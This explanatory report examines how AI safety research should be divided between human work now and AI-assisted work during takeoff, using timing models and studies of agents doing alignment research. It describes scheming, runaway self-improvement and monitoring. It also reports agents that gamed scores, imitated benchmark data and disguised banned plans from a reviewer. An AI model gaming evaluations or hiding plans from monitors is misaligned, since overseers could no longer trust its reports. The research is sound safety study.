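# Dividing AI safety effort between work done now and AI-assisted work during takeoff

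## What is the choice between safety work now and safety work with AI help later?

Safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause catastrophe. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. In 2026 the leading AI companies expect AI systems to do a growing share of their research, including safety research, so anyone working on safety has to decide what to do now and what to leave for later. Some problems may deserve years of human effort today, while others may be easier to solve once AI systems can supply far more labour than people can. But the same labour can also make AI systems more capable, perhaps so quickly that people lose the ability to correct them before the safety work is ready.

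### Alignment, takeoff and the window

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. It is hard partly because AI is "grown more than designed", as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind*. Developers repeat a simple optimisation step using a vast amount of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems and to carry out experiments), and get a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. Even if training teaches the system to behave well in familiar situations, its developers may still be unsure what it will do in unfamiliar ones.

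The most troubling possibility is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats scheming as one form of misalignment, which it defines as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Its example is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although the system knows they are wrong. If those answers were safety research, people could rely on flawed work without realizing it.

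Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more able. Takeoff is the period in which AI does most AI research and AI capabilities may rise much faster than before. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that this becomes a runaway process, in which automated research produces more AI systems and more efficient ones, and these automate still more research. The companies call this recursive self-improvement. AI systems are already integral to research at the leading companies, and Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is coming.

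AI research labour is the research work that AI systems do, measured by the human researcher time it replaces rather than by how long the systems run. OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every human workday in its research organisation in August (*Research acceleration*, 2026), but an agent that runs all day might replace an hour of a researcher's time or a week of it.

The window begins when AI can do a large part of safety research and ends when AI becomes too capable for people to correct. Some authors call it "crunch time", and nobody knows how long it will last.

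In April 2026, Anthropic published a project, later described in *When AI builds itself*, on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day be the weaker party. The project measured how much of the gap a method could close between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. This research involves choosing the problem, deciding how to score results, thinking of methods, writing the code, running the training, reading the results and deciding what to try next. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while agents built on Claude, Anthropic's model, proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. The agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% that two researchers had closed in a week. The result did not carry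 over cleanly to production-scale models.

OpenAI sorts its research into phases that fit this example well: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Its researchers now use agents in every phase, but high-level planning still makes up very little of what the agents write.

### Where the idea came from

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that researchers need not solve the whole alignment problem themselves, since a full solution might be beyond human ability. They could instead aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. The term "alignment MVP" has since come to mean an AI system that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Leike said the AI of 2022 was nowhere near that.

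His main argument was that evaluation is often easier than generation. A researcher who could not think up a good alignment idea might still recognise the best of a hundred, or a million, that a model had produced. Organisations short of talented people could then make alignment progress by spending money on compute. The system would not have to be perfectly aligned. It could work without access to the open internet, and it would be useful even if it withheld some of its knowledge.

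Leike argued that if people cannot judge an AI system's proposals even with AI assistance, they could not judge human proposals either, so doing the research by hand has the same problem. This argument is fair for honest mistakes but weaker for scheming, since human colleagues seldom try to deceive reviewers into accepting a bad alignment proposal.

Leike also conceded a serious downside. Day-to-day alignment research resembles other machine learning research, so a system that helps with alignment may help capabilities research more. He thought capabilities research was heading for automation anyway, in which case work on an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, found this reply confusing and struggled to see how such a tool could do more good than harm. The critic also cited the alignment researcher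 Nate Soares's point that some necessary alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if other parts are easy. A friendlier response on the Alignment Forum, under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, rated getting good research out of early AI systems as about as important as doing alignment directly, and added that doing a lot of alignment research may itself be a great way to learn how to automate it.

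OpenAI took up the idea in 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, planned to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years. OpenAI pledged compute to the team, and Leike discussed the plan in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023). The plan continued after OpenAI dissolved the team.

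### What the companies say in 2026

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own measurements, it already has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It expects the automated researcher to be able to do alignment research too, and gives this as one reason to build it. Pachocki makes a stronger version of the argument in his essay. The field has no satisfactory theory of how an AI system's trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and he thinks it is unlikely to get one soon without the help of more powerful AI. If he is right, some of the most basic safety research is unlikely to be finished before that AI exists. However, OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get all the way to aligned, full recursive self-improvement, and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

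Anthropic already delegates a growing share of AI development to Claude, but what would happen to alignment under full recursive self-improvement is one of the things it is least sure of. Its models might discover solutions that people have missed, or the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as each generation builds the next, until people lose control. Anthropic would therefore like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing while alignment research catches up, and it expects to use that option if other frontier developers verifiably do the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow the improvement of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

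Google DeepMind thinks its safety approach must be ready for AI help. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that acceleration might leave very little calendar time to notice and fix problems, so AI may have to take on more of the safety tasks. They said the approach could be specialised for an automated safety researcher, though that was not their main target. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say the approach has broadly hardly changed. Their team typically targets an AI system with roughly human "raw intelligence" that speeds up progress dramatically through other advantages, such as working faster. The team's work has also moved closer to current products because near-future Gemini models might directly drive AI research, and those would then be the models that need aligning (Shah and Farquhar 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*).

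### The two feedback loops

All of these plans depend on a race between two feedback loops, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described in his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. In the AI capabilities feedback loop, more capable AI systems do more and better capabilities research, which produces still more capable systems. In the AI safety feedback loop, people use the AI systems they can safely use to get better at handling AI. This lets them safely use a more capable generation, which can then help with the next. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important application, but he also includes better risk forecasts, stronger cybersecurity, and help for rivals who want to verify each other's promises.

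Carlsmith uses the term "safety range" for the highest level of capability that developers can handle safely. Disaster becomes a risk when the most capable systems exceed that level. The safety loop can prevent this by expanding the safety range faster than capabilities grow, or by helping people hold capabilities back.

The speed of safety research relative to capabilities research matters more than its absolute speed. As an invented example, suppose the next generation of AI would take people two years to build and two years to make safe. AI help then makes capabilities research ten times as fast, so the new generation arrives in about ten weeks. AI also makes half of the safety research almost instant, but the other half still needs people or slow experiments and takes a year. Safety research is now twice as fast, but it finishes more than nine months after the new generation arrives.

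The arithmetic is an instance of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. At Anthropic, Claude already writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. The law limits capabilities research too, and it is an open question whether safety or capabilities research has more work that AI can't easily speed up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not capture whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. There is at least some sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* that Kavukcuoglu has called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the lab's recent gains.

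Some people think the safety loop cannot get started. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who see an "ordering error" in the plan because people must achieve alignment before they can safely get much out of AI systems. In early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held that humanity should enhance human cognition before attempting alignment, which would probably require a long pause in AI development. Carlsmith takes these views seriously, but he doubts that anyone can secure such a pause and thinks it would be foolish to give up AI help, the most powerful tool available, before seriously trying to use it. In his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he adds that building superintelligence safely might take a lot of work in very little time.

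The disagreement is mainly about whether an AI system can be good enough at safety research to matter while still too weak, or too well guarded, to overpower people. Carlsmith calls this the "sweet spot", which corresponds to the window. He does not claim that it must exist, or that people would stay in it for long. He also worries that talk of AI solving alignment will give companies an excuse to push ahead with dangerous systems, and the plans above do little to ease that worry.

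### What people can do beforehand

Before the window opens, people can do safety research themselves, leave it for AI, prepare it so that AI can extend it, or try to lengthen the window.

Doing the research now makes most sense where the window for AI-assisted work may be short, or where a problem needs a lot of serial time, which is the calendar time a chain of dependent steps takes no matter how many workers there are. Research done now can also improve the AI systems that help with later work. Shah and Farquhar think progress on aligning current models has a good chance of transferring to the models that will substantially accelerate AI research.

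Leaving a problem for AI frees people for other work, but it works only if AI that can do the research arrives in time, somebody assigns it the problem, and people can trust the answer. Carlsmith notes that people may also put AI to work on safety too early, when waiting for slightly more capable AI would have been far more efficient.

Some of the work done now prepares for AI-assisted work later. Anthropic's agents could work for hundreds of hours with little guidance because people had first found a safety problem where results could be scored between a lower and an upper bound. Building tools is also preparation. Google DeepMind's recruitment notice *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* lists "AI assistance that accelerates safety research" among the things the team builds, and the team already has agents that quickly show researchers how a new technique has changed a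 model's behaviour.

People can lengthen the window by slowing capabilities research, or by building security and monitoring good enough to keep more capable systems correctable. If the world is capable of only a limited amount of restraint, Carlsmith suggests, it may do best to use it inside the window, when each extra month also adds research done by AIs. But he is not sure the amount is fixed, because practising restraint early could make it easier later. People who race towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment also invite suspicion.

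The restraint promised so far is modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers this hopelessly inadequate. On his optimistic assumption that self-improvement would continue for six more generations of Claude, the waits add up to twelve weeks. Restraint on one model also does not automatically help safety research. When OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra model in August, other models took up about 85% of the compute freed from Astra-class work.

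One project can serve more than one of these purposes. Google DeepMind's work on keeping AI models' written reasoning readable is present-day safety research, and it may also extend the period in which people can check what more powerful systems are doing.

### Who decides

Individual researchers choose their own projects, but their options depend on the resources they have. Farquhar and Shah point out that their team has frontier models, knowledge of how Google made them and substantial compute, so it can do research that would be hard to do outside such a company. The companies decide how much of these resources their safety teams get and how fast capabilities research proceeds. Funders choose between paying people now and saving money to buy AI research labour later.

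Governments can fund or join in the research. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, will share data and ideas with Google DeepMind and work with it on monitoring AI reasoning, according to its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Governments can also impose rules on every company at once, and the companies are asking for more such rules than now exist. OpenAI wants developers to be legally required to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Pachocki wants mandatory safety bars and international coordination. Anthropic gives the reason in its discussion of pauses. A company could pause alone tomorrow, but that would mostly change which company is ahead.

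## What is an hour of human safety research worth now if AI will soon do most research?

The value of an hour of safety research now depends largely on whether AI help arrives and on how well people must understand a problem before they can use AI's work on it. If help is certain to come and needs little supervision, AI systems will later redo much of today's research with little effort. If help may never come, or is only as good as the people directing it, an hour of research now could be worth nearly as much as if nobody expected AI to help.

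### When labour is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on preventing catastrophe does the most good. He was thinking decades ahead, and the median expert in a survey he cited gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

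But Ord described four effects that favour earlier work. Course setting means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and turning it, which helps more the earlier it happens. Self-improvement means gaining skills, influence or better organisation that last for years. Growth means using labour now to get more later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work. Serial depth is the extent to which a job's steps must be done one after another, as when builders put up a skyscraper floor by floor. He was least certain about this effect, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

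In 2014, Ord guessed that an hour spent on growth or on a better direction could be worth ten times as much as an ordinary hour. He therefore recommended more of that work over the following decade and more direct research afterwards, with exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives the field academic credibility. That decade is over, so even on his schedule it is now time for more direct research.

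In his 2014 argument, Ord did not consider AI systems doing the research. Their labour strengthens one part of the nearsightedness argument, since Ord already counted "tools people later build" as a reason to wait, and an AI researcher is an extreme example. But the danger of working on the wrong thing has shrunk. There were no large language models to experiment on in 2014, whereas researchers today can study what are probably the direct predecessors of the systems that will automate research.

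If AI agents are going to do thousands of researcher-years of work, choosing the right problems becomes more valuable, because a better choice improves all of that work. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that choosing directions well will matter more as research becomes easier to carry out. Three of the five research agendas that Africa's team was considering had not yet found the right precise questions, and more people to write code would not fix that. Africa advises funders to stop paying for implementation capacity and to back senior researchers with good judgement. The advice depends on a forecast, made in March, that AI would not substantially automate such judgement within 18 months. In the Anthropic project published a month later, agents designed the experiments, but people still chose the problem.

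For self-improvement, the skill matters. Being quick at writing experiment code will soon be worth little, while being able to tell a good result from a plausible one may be worth more than before. Growth through recruitment probably loses the most. New researchers take years to train, and Ord's hundred extra human hours look small beside the labour of a large group of agents. (Money also grows, and it can buy AI labour directly, which raises a separate question about when funders should spend.)

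The argument from serial depth gets stronger, because calendar time stays scarce even when labour is plentiful. AI may work through a chain of reasoning much faster than people can, but it can't speed up an experiment that has to run for six months. So serial depth, the effect Ord trusted least in 2014, may now be one of the better reasons to start some research early.

In March 2026 Ord returned to the question of timing in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His median date for transformative AI (roughly, AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress) was 2038, and his 80% range was 3 to 100 years away. He put the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. If the chance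 is instead one in two, the book keeps only half its value, but it might still be better than the alternatives, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

Ord also gave a reason for direct work that was missing in 2014. AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so an hour of work achieves more now. He thinks that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

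### Do human and AI research add or multiply?

People in the field sometimes say that most of the relevant safety work will happen during takeoff, and that work done now is marginal. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel examined the reasoning behind this view in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025).

In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and things go well if people and AI together do enough of it. If AI will do much more of it than people, then people should work on getting research safely out of future AI systems, or on a pause that allows time for this, rather than on slowly adding to the human share.

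In the multiplicative model, human experts become managers of AI researchers. Their ability to direct the AI's work and judge its output limits progress, so better human understanding makes all of the AI labour more useful. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that each unit of expertise people build today could be worth ten times as much research output in the window, though he doesn't derive that figure. He also thinks the multiplicative model favours very ambitious ideas, which the next generation of AI is less likely to make obsolete.

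*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) shows more generally that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The multiplicative model has a severe bottleneck, human understanding, which the additive model lacks.

Other sciences offer some evidence of how much human understanding matters. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts how the microbiologist José Penadés gave an AI agent a problem his team had spent most of a decade on. Within two days the agent returned five possible explanations, with the team's own unpublished answer ranked first. Penadés recognised it immediately because he already had the evidence for it. A newcomer would have seen it as one of five hypotheses, each needing laboratory work.

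In a contrasting case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He drew on decades of expertise to choose two candidates, and the agent chose three. Neither of his worked in tests on human liver cells, but two of the agent's did. Five drugs is a tiny sample, but the case shows why the multiplicative model doesn't hold everywhere. Peltz didn't need to understand why the agent's choices were good, because he could test them on liver cells.

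Human expertise therefore adds the most value to AI's work where nobody has an easy and trustworthy way to test it. Much safety research is hard to test, and a scheming AI system would make it harder. Even with honest systems, one invented claim can ruin a long piece of work, and finding it may take a scientist with deep expertise. A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post found that, in everyday use, the language models of the time helped only with questions the commenter could almost answer already, because they usually gave a series of convincing wrong answers before the right one.

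A different commenter accepted that supervision would be a bottleneck but drew a different conclusion. Suppose a researcher wants AI to solve some problem X in the window. The researcher could work on X now, in order to supervise AI's work on it later, or could work on methods for supervising AI in general, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning or internal activity, so that people can use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe. The commenter expected the general methods to help more, even with X, because a shortage of expert supervisors would be brief compared with the problem of having a powerful model that nobody dares to use. The commenter also expected better supervision to help with everyone else's problems.

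One objection was that nobody can measure "the same risk of catastrophe". Expert estimates of the chance of an AI disaster run from 99% to 0.0001%, and narrowing that range would take the kind of basic scientific progress that comes from working on X. The commenter replied that the relevant risk is much narrower. It is the chance that one tested model, used in one particular way, causes one particular disaster. If even that has no agreed number, the commenter said, the test could be whether "the safety team is equally worried" about both plans.

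The commenter's argument is stronger when it comes to choosing between methods. A team can learn that one monitor catches more deliberate sabotage than another without knowing the absolute level of any risk. But someone eventually has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, and "equally worried" is little help if the team doesn't know how worried it should be. Research that helps the team find out is therefore also worth people's time, even when it looks like work on a single problem.

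The human multiplier may also be temporary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the period in which AI takes over all of AI research has already begun. Once AI systems also direct and judge the work, a human manager's expertise no longer limits how much gets done. That expertise might still affect whether people hand over the role at the right time and to a system they can trust with it.

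### Work that AI cannot reach

Both models treat AI labour as one large quantity. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that this is a mistake. Both work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In their model research is like picking apples from a tree, where people can reach every apple but an AI agent can reach only the lower ones. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then

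apples remaining = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

where h is human effort and a is AI effort, each scaled by how fast that worker finds apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick. The second counts the high ones, where only h appears.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and people have already done enough work to pick half of all the apples, choosing at random. If unlimited AI effort then clears every low apple, 10% of the original apples remain. Without the human work, 20% would remain. Only the work spent on high apples made a difference in the end, and that was one fifth of the total. An extra hour of random picking is therefore worth a fifth of what it would be worth if no AI help were coming.

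Researchers who can tell which problems AI will remain unable to solve can work on those instead of choosing at random, and much less of their work's value will be lost. But each generation of AI can solve harder problems, so a problem that looks too hard for AI today could be easy for it by the time AI-assisted work begins in earnest.

Simple totals of AI labour can also mislead under this model, because running an agent for twice as long does not give twice the research if it has already found most of what it can find. Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes mainly from capabilities research and mathematics. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a new human-developed training algorithm called Muon cut the time by 21%, while the AI-assisted changes Cunningham and Shetty describe, as of April, each cut it by about 1%. AI has improved a lot since April, which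 means a larger λ in this model, but until λ reaches 1, some of the work can be done only by people.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that people do 2,000 researcher-years of safety research before takeoff, and that AI adds the equivalent of 10,000 more if its help arrives.

In the additive model, the total is 12,000 researcher-years. If people do 10% more, they add 200 researcher-years, and the total rises by about 1.7%. Suppose instead that AI's usable output is always five times the human work done beforehand. If people then do 10% more, they contribute 2,200 researcher-years and AI contributes 11,000, so the total rises by 10% to 13,200. In an intermediate case, where 10% more human work makes AI's usable output 5% larger, the total rises by 700, or 5.8%.

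Next, suppose AI help has only a 50% chance of arriving. The calculation must now compare the value of research in a world that has little of it with its value in a world that has a lot. A common assumption is that value grows as the logarithm of the total amount of research, so every doubling adds the same value. This makes sense if people have very little idea how much research safety requires, and think the requirement is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 20,000.

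With a logarithm, one more researcher-year is worth 1 divided by the total. In the additive model this gives:

- If help never arrives, the total is 2,000, and the extra year is worth 1/2,000. Multiplying by the 50% chance gives 0.00025.
- If help arrives, the total is 12,000, and the extra year is worth 1/12,000. Multiplying by 50% gives about 0.00004.

The sum is about 0.00029. Roughly 86% of it, and of the value of an extra hour, comes from the cases where help never arrives. The extra work counts six times as much in those cases because it adds to a total that is six times smaller.

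If everyone knew that no AI help was coming, the extra year would be worth 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The prospect of AI help reduces that to 0.00029, so the hour keeps 58% of its value even though AI would do five sixths of all the research if it came. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumptions | Share of an extra hour's value that comes from cases without AI help | Value of the hour, compared with knowing that no AI help will come |
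|---|---|---|
| As above | 86% | 58% |
| 90% chance that help arrives | 40% | 25% |
| AI adds 100,000 researcher-years | 98% | 51% |
| AI's usable output is proportional to human work | 50% | 100% |

The value of a human hour depends much more on how likely AI is to help than on how much it would help. Making AI ten times as productive barely lowers that value, because there is a 50% chance that people will have to work without AI, which keeps the value of an hour from falling below half of what it would be if AI were never going to help. In the last row, AI doesn't lower the value of an hour at all, since 10% more human work produces 10% more research whether or not AI helps.

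The 86% depends heavily on what the world is like if AI help never arrives. AI progress may have slowed, giving people many more years to work. If they do another 8,000 researcher-years, today's extra hour adds to a total of 10,000 rather than 2,000, and the share falls to 55%. Or AI may have become dangerous before it became useful. Humans would then do all the research, but might have little chance to apply it. If research is only a tenth as likely to matter in such a world, the 86% falls to about 38%.

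The 86% also depends on the logarithm. If everyone knew that safety required exactly 12,100 researcher-years, 200 more from people would be decisive only if AI helps, whereas if the requirement were 2,100, they would be decisive only if it doesn't. Nobody knows the requirement, so spreading the probability widely is reasonable, but someone with a strong view about how hard alignment is should not use the 86%.

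### Which projects to postpone

An average hour of human research may keep most of its value, even though an hour spent on code that AI will soon write keeps very little. Ethan Mollick explained the argument for postponing such work in January 2024 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, using an analogy to space travel. With today's rockets, a trip to Barnard's Star would take 12,000 years. A fusion-powered ship, if people ever build one, could get there in less than fifty. Later ships would overtake travellers who leave now, so those travellers would do better to wait. Mollick, who had spent years building teaching games, thought he should have waited on at least two of his large projects.

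In early 2025, *You should delay engineering-heavy research* applied this to technical safety research. It argued that AI was improving much faster at writing research code than at producing ideas, and suggested assuming that coding time halves every year. It advised researchers to write down, before starting a large project, why the project needs doing this year rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering effort.

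Unlike the space traveller, a researcher who waits will usually finish later. As a reader of Mollick's newsletter pointed out, a project already under way can adopt new AI models as they appear, whereas a spaceship can't adopt new engines. Suppose a project needs three years of coding with today's tools. If coding speed keeps doubling each year and the team keeps up, the project will be done in about 1.6 years if the team starts now, and in about 2.0 years if it starts a year from now. Waiting a year would be faster only if the team could never change the tools it started with. The work would then take a year and a half, so the team would finish after two and a half years instead of three. When the team can upgrade, waiting still saves it about seven months of labour, which it can use for something else. That can be well worth the delay, but only if the result isn't urgent and the team has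 something better to do in the meantime.

The post's author also reviewed five of their own papers from 2024 and judged about half of them to have been mistimed. One described a competition in which some teams tried to extract secrets from language models and others tried to stop them. Most of the labour went into building the platform, and the models were soon out of date, so the same study would have taken less work and been more relevant in 2026. Another paper, on checking AI forecasts for consistency, ran to 56 pages when a quick 15-page version might have been enough. The author thought two papers were well timed. One exposed a security weakness, and such findings lose value quickly. The other showed that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, and other researchers had already built on that result. The badly timed papers involved a lot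 of engineering for results that few people needed yet. That pattern is believable, although it comes from one person assessing their own work, with no way of seeing what would have happened otherwise.

*Automating AI Safety* (2025) suggests writing the proposal for a large engineering project now and leaving the implementation to AI agents later. In its example, a researcher completes ten small projects in six months and then the large one in two more, instead of spending seven months on the large one alone. It makes an exception for large projects that would speed up many other people's work, such as ControlArena, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

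The strongest reason not to wait is that people learn by doing the work, and those who wait miss that learning. Mollick calls this the learning trap. He could get AI to help him design a game only because he had spent years designing games himself. If the multiplicative model is even partly right, a researcher who puts off every difficult project will have plenty of AI labour when the window opens but a poor sense of what to do with it. Mollick suggests running such projects with more experiments and less polish, so that people still learn but with less labour.

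Some results also need time to spread. A demonstration meant to change policy, or a paper meant to open a new line of research, achieves nothing until other people act on it, and AI can't do much to speed that up. New tools also take time to adopt. *Automating AI Safety* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that integration delays and other difficulties in speeding up safety work might cancel half the benefit of AI help.

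Researchers who postpone work also risk waiting too long. One reader of the 2025 post liked the idea of preparing for a final sprint on safety but worried that people would miss the moment to start without noticing. Nearly two years have now passed, most of the delay the post discussed, and AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. A researcher who shelved an engineering-heavy project in January 2025 probably has little reason to keep waiting.

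## How much safety research can AI systems already do?

AI agents can already carry out whole pieces of safety research if people first turn the problem into something an experiment can score. On such problems, agents have achieved better results than experienced researchers, although the researchers had less time or fewer attempts. There is much less evidence about problems without a good score, and AI companies' published figures do not show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities research.

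### Agents as safety researchers

In Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak supervisors, by Wen and colleagues, the agents that closed 97% of the gap worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. At $150 an hour, the rate that a later study paid its human researchers, 800 hours of human work would have cost $120,000. The study shows that agents' time is cheap, but not that an hour of it is worth more than an hour of a person's. The two people who closed 23% of the gap had about a week, so if each worked forty hours, the agents worked ten times as many hours as the two combined.

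The failure to transfer cleanly to production-scale models is a more serious limit. An agent that tests many ideas against a single score can easily find one that works only on the models and data it used.

In the later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined this problem much more thoroughly. They had agents train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into accepting a harmful request).

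For each failure, four agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 first surveyed the existing research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, picked a method, and had to describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not change its explanation to fit them. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate evaluator scored the outcome.

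Every failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that training had achieved:

closed fraction = (trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the fractions together, a model that fails to improve on any one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent could not score well by neglecting some of the tests. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

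For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agents' methods beat the untrained model there too, on almost every failure and at almost every length of conversation.

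These checks make the results more convincing than April's, but they also show how much the results depended on people. The agents' methods did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to work against, but the agents succeeded when somebody had built several good tests of the same failure from different angles.

### The comparison with people

The study also recruited 28 human researchers, who had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

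This is less decisive than it sounds, because the people had one attempt each and never saw a result, whereas the agents could learn from every failure and kept the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues do not treat the human and agent results as directly comparable. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

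In a second, more surprising comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. The multiplicative model would predict the guided agents to do better, but it is weakest where tests are quick and trustworthy, and these agents could test an idea in half an hour.

The agents also relied on human expertise through published research, though they may not need an expert to tell them what to try next. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. When the researchers removed the survey of existing research, the share of the gap that agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although that was a single run.

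Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer (some did more than one of these). Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the study reported. The 2.4% counts only what the monitors recognised as cheating. Subtler errors that reviewers miss are a separate and harder problem.

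Chen and colleagues also ran an early test of a situation closer to takeoff, when AI systems might have to align their own successors. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 by addressing all ten failures together. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent's solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for other models used hundreds of thousands.

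That comparison favors the agent. The early version had already received some training on alignment-relevant data, and the agent was working directly to improve results on the kind of Petri audit that produced the final score. Anthropic's full training also has to address far more than ten failures. Still, a weaker model measurably improved the behavior of a stronger production model in less than three days.

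### Choosing which experiments to run

The agents in both studies could try many bad ideas. Researchers working on harder safety problems may not be able to, because each experiment could take days or need a large share of the available compute. An AI system's ability to pick the right experiment matters more for those problems.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models can direct research by separating the choice of experiments from the coding. A model or a human expert described experiments in words and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent implemented the experiments. The model or expert had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The eight tasks range from choosing training data to aligning models against adversarial prompts, so only part of the test concerns safety. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task,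 and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

They measured how much computing time each participant needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing time and the model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

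The multiplier of the best models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Recent models reach a good result much sooner than their predecessors did, but the quality of models' final results, regardless of speed, doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period and did not accelerate.

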